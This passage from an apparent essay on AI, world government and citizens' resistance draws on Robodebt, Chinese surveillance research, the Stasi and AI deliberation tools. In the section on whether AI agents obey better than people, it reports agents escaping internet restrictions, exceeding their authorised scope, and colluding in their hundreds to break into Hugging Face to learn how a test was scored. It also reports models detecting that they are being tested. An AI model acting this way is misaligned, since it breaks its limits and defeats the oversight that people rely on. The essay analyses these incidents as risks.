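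AI has had at least one reported success in exposing a corrupt official. In January 2025, an anti-corruption body in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several tenders, and found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pass on to members of review committees. NDTV's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* takes the case from a documentary by China's state broadcaster, which had good reason to choose a case that went well. An investigator in the documentary complained that there were too many tenders for people to examine, so AI was doing checks that staff lacked the capacity to do.

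Central orders may stop a county from switching off a system it dislikes, but they do not settle who decides which alerts to pursue. A discipline commission that receives 500 alerts and has time for 50 can leave alerts about its friends among the 450 it does not pursue, much as the prefecture's propaganda department did with its complaints.

### Robodebt

Officials who resist or question an order sometimes prevent a disaster. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when a central agency automates a mistake. It used no AI in the modern sense. The welfare agency, Centrelink, compared people's annual incomes in tax office records with the incomes they had declared every two weeks while claiming benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year.

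For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she is out of work. The tax office has a record of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to the fortnights when she had no income and bills her for benefits she was entitled to.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff had also used income averaging, but they had checked cases by hand and asked employers for records. Robodebt left it to recipients to prove the system wrong, often with payslips from several years earlier. Centrelink went from starting about 20,000 such reviews a year to starting about 20,000 a week. The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaging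 alone could not establish a debt. It later refunded the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. The responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had been told that the proposal needed a change in legislation, but he took it to Cabinet without saying so, and the commission found that Cabinet was misled. Tribunal members later ruled against individual debts, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court examined the method for years. Automation ensured that headquarters' orders were almost always applied to citizens, but it did not help citizens' objections reach headquarters.

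A chain of command that follows orders faithfully carries out mistaken orders as thoroughly as good ones. Australia applied one method everywhere, so nobody could compare neighbours, which can expose a bad forestry scheme. The 433,000 people affected were about 1.7 per cent of Australia's population, and the same share of the world's population would be more than 140 million. The Australian scheme lasted four years even though courts could rule against the government and newspapers could report on it.

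### AI in government offices in 2025 and 2026

Robodebt followed a rule simple enough for anyone to write down. Governments now use language models for tasks that need something closer to judgement, although a human official still signs most decisions.

Albania went furthest in name when its prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. He said it would take over the awarding of public contracts to make tenders free of corruption. But people had to build and run Diella, and the state agency responsible for it awarded contracts of its own. That December, prosecutors placed the agency's director under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation did not concern Diella's decisions, but it illustrates how the principal-agent problem can move to the people who run the software when software replaces lower-level officials.

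ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office set up by President Trump, had used an AI tool to find contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and flagged more than 2,000. It valued over a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Veterans Affairs said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any. The tool let a few people at the centre examine thousands of local arrangements in weeks, which would have been impossible by hand, but it also made errors on over a thousand contracts at once.

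Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a test in six states in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Only a human clinician may refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, so they have a reason to recommend refusing care that patients need. Automating part of the decision has therefore given the government a new agent whose interests differ from its own.

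Evaluations of such tools have mostly measured how much time they save. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, those who used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, said it saved them 26 minutes a day. A 2025 evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade also found that users reported saving time, but found no solid evidence that they had become more productive. Neither study tested whether AI makes officials follow central policy more closely, so neither provides a better number than the 90 per cent in the chain example.

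### Whether AI agents obey better than people

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, lacks some of the motives that spoiled the Chinese reports. It has no home county to protect and no promotion to lose at 58. A government can keep a complete record of what the agent does. It can also run the agent through thousands of practice cases before giving it any power, which is impossible with a provincial governor.

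Developers' disclosures in 2026 show that automation does not guarantee obedience. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Earlier that month, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

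Outside testers have found similar behaviour. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model.

Montesquieu's governors neglected their orders, while these agents pursued a task beyond the limits that people had set. The two faults would pose different problems for a ruler. If a tax collector is lazy, money goes uncollected and the treasury eventually notices. An agent told to close the tax gap might collect all of the money illegally, and the treasury, seeing excellent figures, might not notice.

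Agents can also work to the measure instead of the purpose, as Chinese cities did when they cleaned the air around their monitors. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was being scored. The agents' cooperation matters for government because a common safeguard against a dishonest official is to have another official check his work. This does little good if the two collude, and collusion may be easy for agents built from the same model.

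Human error was part of the cause in some cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. An agent that misunderstands the limits of its authority can do as much damage as one that ignores them. A world administration would have thousands of overlapping rules about who may see or change which records, and somebody would set one up wrongly every day.

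These incidents cannot be used to compare how often AI agents and human officials disobey. Most came from tests of computer hacking or from training, where developers give models difficult goals and look for failures. An agent that can only approve or refuse applications for fishing licences has far fewer ways to exceed its orders. Developers also found many of these problems before release, and they may learn to correct them. But models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it appears. An agent that replaced a governor would also need wide powers, as the governor did, because unforeseen events need quick decisions.

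Replacing human offices with copies of one AI model would change the pattern of failure, even if the model were very reliable. If 1,000 human offices each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading an order, about ten will get it wrong, and their neighbours may notice. If 1,000 copies of one model have the same error rate but all read the order in the same way, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them will get it wrong, and otherwise none will. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases. The centre can find and correct ten mistaken offices by comparing them with the other 990, but comparing offices can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

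A government could guard against this by using models from several developers and by keeping people to review a sample of cases. Both precautions would reduce the speed and uniformity that made automation attractive, and human review would again make the government rely on officials it could not fully monitor. The reviewers would have to understand the work well enough to recognize the software's errors, and their superiors would have to be willing to hear their objections.

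## Could the governed still resist a world authority that uses AI?

Besides the officials inside a government, the people it governs can object to its orders, and Kant relied on their objections. He denied that subjects have a right to rebel, and in *On the Common Saying* (8:304) he treated freedom of the pen as the only safeguard of the people's rights. He expected people who argued in public about the laws to become better at judging them. He also expected rulers to drop any plan that would turn everyone against them if announced.

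Fang thinks this safeguard would fail in a world state, however much technology helped it to govern, because he doubts that technology can make people care about a government so far from their lives. Few would follow its decisions, and its laws would be so abstract that few could tell how they were affected. Kant thought people join public debate partly from love of honour and partly from self-interest, and Fang expects both motives to be weak in a world state. A few intellectuals might still criticise the rulers, but in Kant's view criticism restrains a ruler only if it might rouse the general public.

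Fang does not think local politics would enable citizens to resist a world authority. In Kant's theory, local governments have only the power that the supreme power grants them, so citizens who held their mayor accountable would still have no control over the central government.

### Community size and participation

For evidence that size discourages people, Fang cites a review of earlier research, McDonnell (2020), in *Municipality size, political efficacy and political participation*. It concluded that people in smaller municipalities take more part in local politics and have a greater sense of political efficacy, the belief that they can understand politics and influence it. Slides from a talk the year before, McDonnell (2019), in *Political alienation and council amalgamations*, give a count of the findings:

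| What researchers measured | Lower in larger municipalities | Higher | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's own ability to take part | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief that the authorities respond | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Voting in municipal elections | 26 | 1 | 10 |
| Contacting politicians or officials | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Attending meetings | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Taking part in a political party | 3 | 0 | 1 |

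The findings are consistent in direction, but counting them does not show how large the effects are, and more than a quarter of those on voting show no clear relationship. People in small towns may also differ from city people in other ways. Municipal mergers are a better test because they place the same people in a larger unit. Denmark cut its municipalities from 271 to 98 in 2007. David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, found that people in merged municipalities became less confident in their ability to take part in local politics. Maarten Allers and colleagues (2021), in *Is small beautiful?*, found that mergers in the Netherlands lowered turnout in municipal elections.

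These results are good evidence about towns, but the world has about 40,000 times as many people as the largest municipality on McDonnell's charts of Australian turnout, which has about 200,000. The research also compares governments with similar powers, and people often take more interest in a larger government when it has more power. About a third of voters usually turn out for English local elections, while 60 per cent voted in the British general election of 2024. In India's general election that year, about 640 million people voted, or 66 per cent of the electorate.

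Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007) offer an explanation in *Voting as a Rational Choice*. In a larger electorate each voter is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. Suppose the chance of deciding a close election is 10 divided by the number of voters, N. Suppose also that the better policy is worth $1,000 to a voter personally, and that he would give $1 for each other voter to have it. The value of his vote to him, in dollars, is then roughly

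(10/N) × (1,000 + N)

Self-interest contributes 20 cents to this total in a town with 50,000 voters and almost nothing in a world with 5 billion, while concern for others contributes $10 in both.

Fang is therefore right about self-interest, but his conclusion also requires concern for strangers to fade as their number grows. Kant thought it did, and Fang quotes his lectures on ethics, where he says that the friend of all humanity spreads his affection so widely that he loses any attachment to individuals. Turnout in the European Union gives this some support. Only 51 per cent of voters voted in the 2024 European Parliament election, fewer than usually vote in most members' national elections. But the Parliament cannot raise taxes or choose a government by itself, and a world state could do far more to its citizens than the Union can.

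Voting every few years takes much less attention than Kant wanted from the public. American evidence on isolated state capitals supports Fang on this point, since people far from the capital knew less about state politics. A world state might have high turnout in its elections even if its citizens never examined most of its laws.

### What surveillance does to protest

Even an interested public needs to be able to act together to resist. China's police have bought large amounts of facial-recognition software since the early 2010s, and one 2018 contract required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared such purchases with 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases rose by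 about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the software reduced unrest, because the police buy more of it where people protest more. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police cannot change. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, weather favourable to protest increased unrest by about a quarter less. Where the police also had more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

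Police forces that bought the software later hired fewer people, and more of their recruits did desk work, so fewer officers are in a position to refuse an order to attack a crowd.

The evidence that the software suppresses protest is weaker than the evidence that protest leads to purchases. In the simplest comparison, the reduction of a quarter just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, though it is significant after an adjustment for population. Fewer protests also do not mean that people are more content. Beraja and colleagues say that their findings do not show that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

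Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) starts with a dictator who cannot tell radicals, who are determined to oppose him, from moderates, who are only mildly discontented. He therefore has to spend money on welfare and public services for everyone, so that the moderates stay at home and the radicals are too few to succeed. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

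Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance project that reached Chinese counties at different times. Its first phase, which finished in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafes. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop him before he left. Unlike the Qing emperors, a government with this system could keep some petitions from arriving. A second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

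Compared with other counties, those that completed the first phase early increased their spending on police and courts and spent less on welfare and farming. The camera projects led to more detentions of activists. Local security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, so the first result might partly reflect action against crime. The detention figures avoid this problem but include only cases that human rights groups heard about. Together, the two measures are fairly strong evidence that better information made these local governments harsher and less generous. Most of the period Xu studied came before modern AI.

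Xu's result is relevant to a despotism in which people have enough to live on but no influence. A ruler who has to buy off discontent has a reason to keep people comfortable, and surveillance weakens that reason. However, Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on income from natural resources. A world state with a large income from AI could afford both to watch people and to pay them.

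### What informers left behind in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 189,000 informers when the regime fell, roughly one for every 90 people. Its district offices recruited informers at different rates, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have very different numbers of them. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared such counties in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*. More than a decade after the Stasi closed, people in the more heavily watched counties still trusted strangers and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and higher unemployment, and fewer were self-employed.

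People who do not trust each other find it hard to organise, so surveillance that damages trust may weaken resistance long after it ends. AI might do less of this damage than informers did. East Germans had to wonder which of their colleagues and friends were Stasi informers, while surveillance by camera does not require anyone to betray a friend. If trust survives, people have a better chance of organising when an opportunity comes. But they may also resent the surveillance less, since it intrudes less visibly on their lives.

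East Germany's informers did not save its government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but the country's leaders no longer had Soviet troops behind them and were not ready to shoot a crowd of that size. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras and phone tracking, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. The spread of the virus and the weak economy also pushed it to act, so the protests may not have been decisive. They still show that heavy surveillance does not always prevent people from gathering.

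### Surveillance systems in democracies and autocracies

Kant's hope for gradual reform depends on citizens who can criticise a government and institutions that have to answer them. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined six AI systems to see whether such institutions keep surveillance within bounds:

| System | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads vehicle number plates |
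| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a police watchlist |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Scored welfare applications in Amsterdam for further investigation |
| Lavender | Israel | Marks people in Gaza as suspected militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines police data on people in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro |

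Sania and colleagues followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared the features that help authoritarian practices, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ significantly between kinds of regime. Governments reused administrative records for policing or political punishment. Laws had gaps and did not deter misuse, and staff did not follow the rules meant to keep a human in charge. Some systems also recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups.

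Their other main finding is that central systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight, and that systems divided among many companies and agencies escaped it too because nobody was clearly responsible for the whole. This weakens the hope that a federal world authority would be safe because its members ran their own police. If 200 governments each operated part of a shared system, a citizen might be unable to find out which one had wronged him.

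The comparison cannot show how common these problems are, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that already counted as surveillance or predictive policing and had enough public documents in English. They also set aside differences of scale and purpose, so the comparison includes both one city's welfare check and a military targeting system. Similar features can also lead to different outcomes. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after a 2023 test on real applications showed it was biased, whereas people in Xinjiang had no comparable way to get rid of the police platform.

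### Evidence from states that have neighbours

All these studies concern states that exist alongside other states, and much of the evidence comes from outside the country studied. Xu took his data on 4,531 detentions from a list that a US congressional commission keeps with the help of human rights groups. Beraja and colleagues took their protest data from a database of news reports from around the world. Human Rights Watch, based in New York, learned how the Xinjiang platform worked by reverse-engineering a copy of the police app. Lichter and colleagues could study the Stasi's informers because the regime had fallen. In a repressive world state, nobody could collect such evidence from a safe place, and citizens would find it harder to learn how much others were resisting.

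Xu gives the risk of international sanctions as one reason why stable dictatorships usually arrest particular opponents instead of attacking whole groups. A world state would face no foreign sanctions, though mass violence would still harm its economy and might divide its leaders. His results may therefore understate how violent a world despotism would be.

The studies of China also compare districts under the same national government. If organisers moved their protests from districts with more police AI to districts with less, the software would reduce unrest more in the heavily policed districts than in the country as a whole. Organisers could not move their protests in this way if a state used the software everywhere. But news of arrests in a heavily watched district may frighten people elsewhere, in which case the comparison would underestimate the effect. Single-country studies can therefore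 identify ways in which surveillance weakens resistance, but they cannot reliably show how much it would do so in a world state.

### Translation and the separation of peoples

Kant relied on differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart (8:367), but admitted that these differences also cause hatred and give pretexts for war. He hoped that people would agree more on principles as culture advanced, and would live in a peace based on lively competition. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:123), he wrote that the differences prevent states from merging before people have become morally better.

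Machine translation weakens the language barrier. Google Translate supported more than 240 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages after a 2024 expansion, and by 2025 ordinary phones and earphones could translate conversations as people spoke. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, 2019) found that a new translation system on eBay raised exports through the site by 10.9 per cent. But buyers and sellers already have a reason to understand each other, and citizens of distant countries may not.

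The European Union has long translated its laws into all its official languages, now 24, yet most Europeans still follow politics mainly through their national media. Translation makes a worldwide debate possible but does not give people a reason to join it, and Fang thinks technology cannot supply that reason. Translation does even less to resolve religious disagreements, because believers who understand each other perfectly may still disagree about who has the authority to make law.

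A world authority could use AI translation too. Speaking a small language once gave people some privacy from a distant government, which needed local interpreters to understand them. The US Marines sent messages in Navajo during the Second World War because the Japanese could not understand it. AI still works less well in languages with little written material, so their speakers still have some of this privacy, but better translation would let censors as well as fellow citizens read those languages.

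### AI that helps people deliberate

Fang quotes Habermas's remark in the 1990s that no global public sphere yet existed, because distant people lacked structures for discussing the same subjects at the same time. A team at Google DeepMind later named an AI mediator the "Habermas Machine" after him. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

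Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the trials. In a direct comparison, they preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the exercise. The preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. But AI can work at a scale that people cannot, since five billion adults in groups of five would need a billion mediators.

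*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes other early trials. When an AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing about gun control, they accepted about two-thirds of its suggestions, and people then thought better of the conversation and had more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In mixed groups of Afghans, an AI's participation led women to contribute a wider range of ideas.

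In a larger exercise in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's, and AI from Jigsaw, a Google unit, summarised the results. But they were discussing their own town, and Fang's doubt is about affairs much farther away. In a survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that Germans were less willing to join a deliberation when they learned that AI would help to run it.

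AI seems more useful against the other kind of remoteness that Fang describes, the abstractness of global laws. It could explain to a fisherman how a long statute on the oceans would affect his licence. *Powerless in the digital age?* (2023) proposes that online information helps people feel informed about politics, which leads them to take part online. If so, good explanations might bring some people into a debate they would otherwise ignore.

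Kant would have worried about how much people relied on an AI's explanations of the law. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (8:35), he complains that people find it comfortable to let a book understand for them and a pastor have a conscience for them. An AI that reads every law for its users could make them better informed, but it could also do their judging for them, which would give whoever trained it influence over their judgement.

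A repressive authority would have a further reason to run such a mediator. People give the Habermas Machine their honest opinions in private, and it predicts how each of them will react to a proposal. Xu's dictator lacks this information. A government could use the answers to improve its laws or to decide whom to arrest, and people who suspected they might be arrested for their answers would stop giving honest ones. The British and Kentucky trials could not test this effect, because their participants had no reason to fear the government.

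### AI that persuades

In 2024 it was uncertain whether AI could persuade people better than humans. Summerfield and colleagues report that messages written by GPT-4 were more persuasive than those of political consultants in one study, while messages by Claude 3 Opus were no more persuasive than those of ordinary people in another. Three studies found no clear benefit from adapting a message to its reader.

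The evidence that AI can persuade people has since become much stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the most effective methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had beaten champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

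The donations are the most important result here because they show that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in a survey. In principle, citizens could use AI to persuade each other to care about a distant injustice, overcoming the indifference that Fang expects. But people who act because AI-written arguments persuaded them are not necessarily using their own reason, and for Kant the point of public debate was that people should use it.

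The effect of AI persuasion on resistance depends largely on who can use it. In a free election, rival parties can all use AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out. A world authority that controlled the strongest models could use them to persuade everyone, while its critics relied on weaker ones. People in experiments agree to talk to the AI, but those who distrust the government might refuse to talk to its AI. They would lose that option if the same AI also handled their pensions and medical appointments.

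### Who adopts the tools first

Fang argues that rulers have stronger motives and more resources than individuals to use new technology, so technology will strengthen governments before it strengthens the public. The record is more mixed. Egyptian protesters organised on Facebook in January 2011, and the government had so little control over what they did there that it shut down almost the whole country's internet. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that talk of "liberation technology" then gave way to a wave of repression through targeted surveillance, blocked websites and disinformation.

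In that case citizens adopted the technology first and governments caught up. Generative AI also spread quickly among the public, but facial recognition followed the course Fang expects. It is most useful to someone with a camera on every street and a database of identity photographs, and Chinese police forces bought more of it within three months of a protest. Beraja and colleagues add that the firms that won these contracts later produced more software for both government and commercial customers, so the purchases helped improve the technology.

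Fang's claim therefore holds best for tools that depend on official records or legal powers. Citizens can move as fast as governments with tools that anyone can download, but only while someone is free to supply those tools. Hong Kong protesters used an app called HKmap.live to track the police. Apple removed it from its app store in October 2019 after criticism in China's state media, but the protesters could still use the website. A world authority could have ordered the website shut down too, wherever its servers were.
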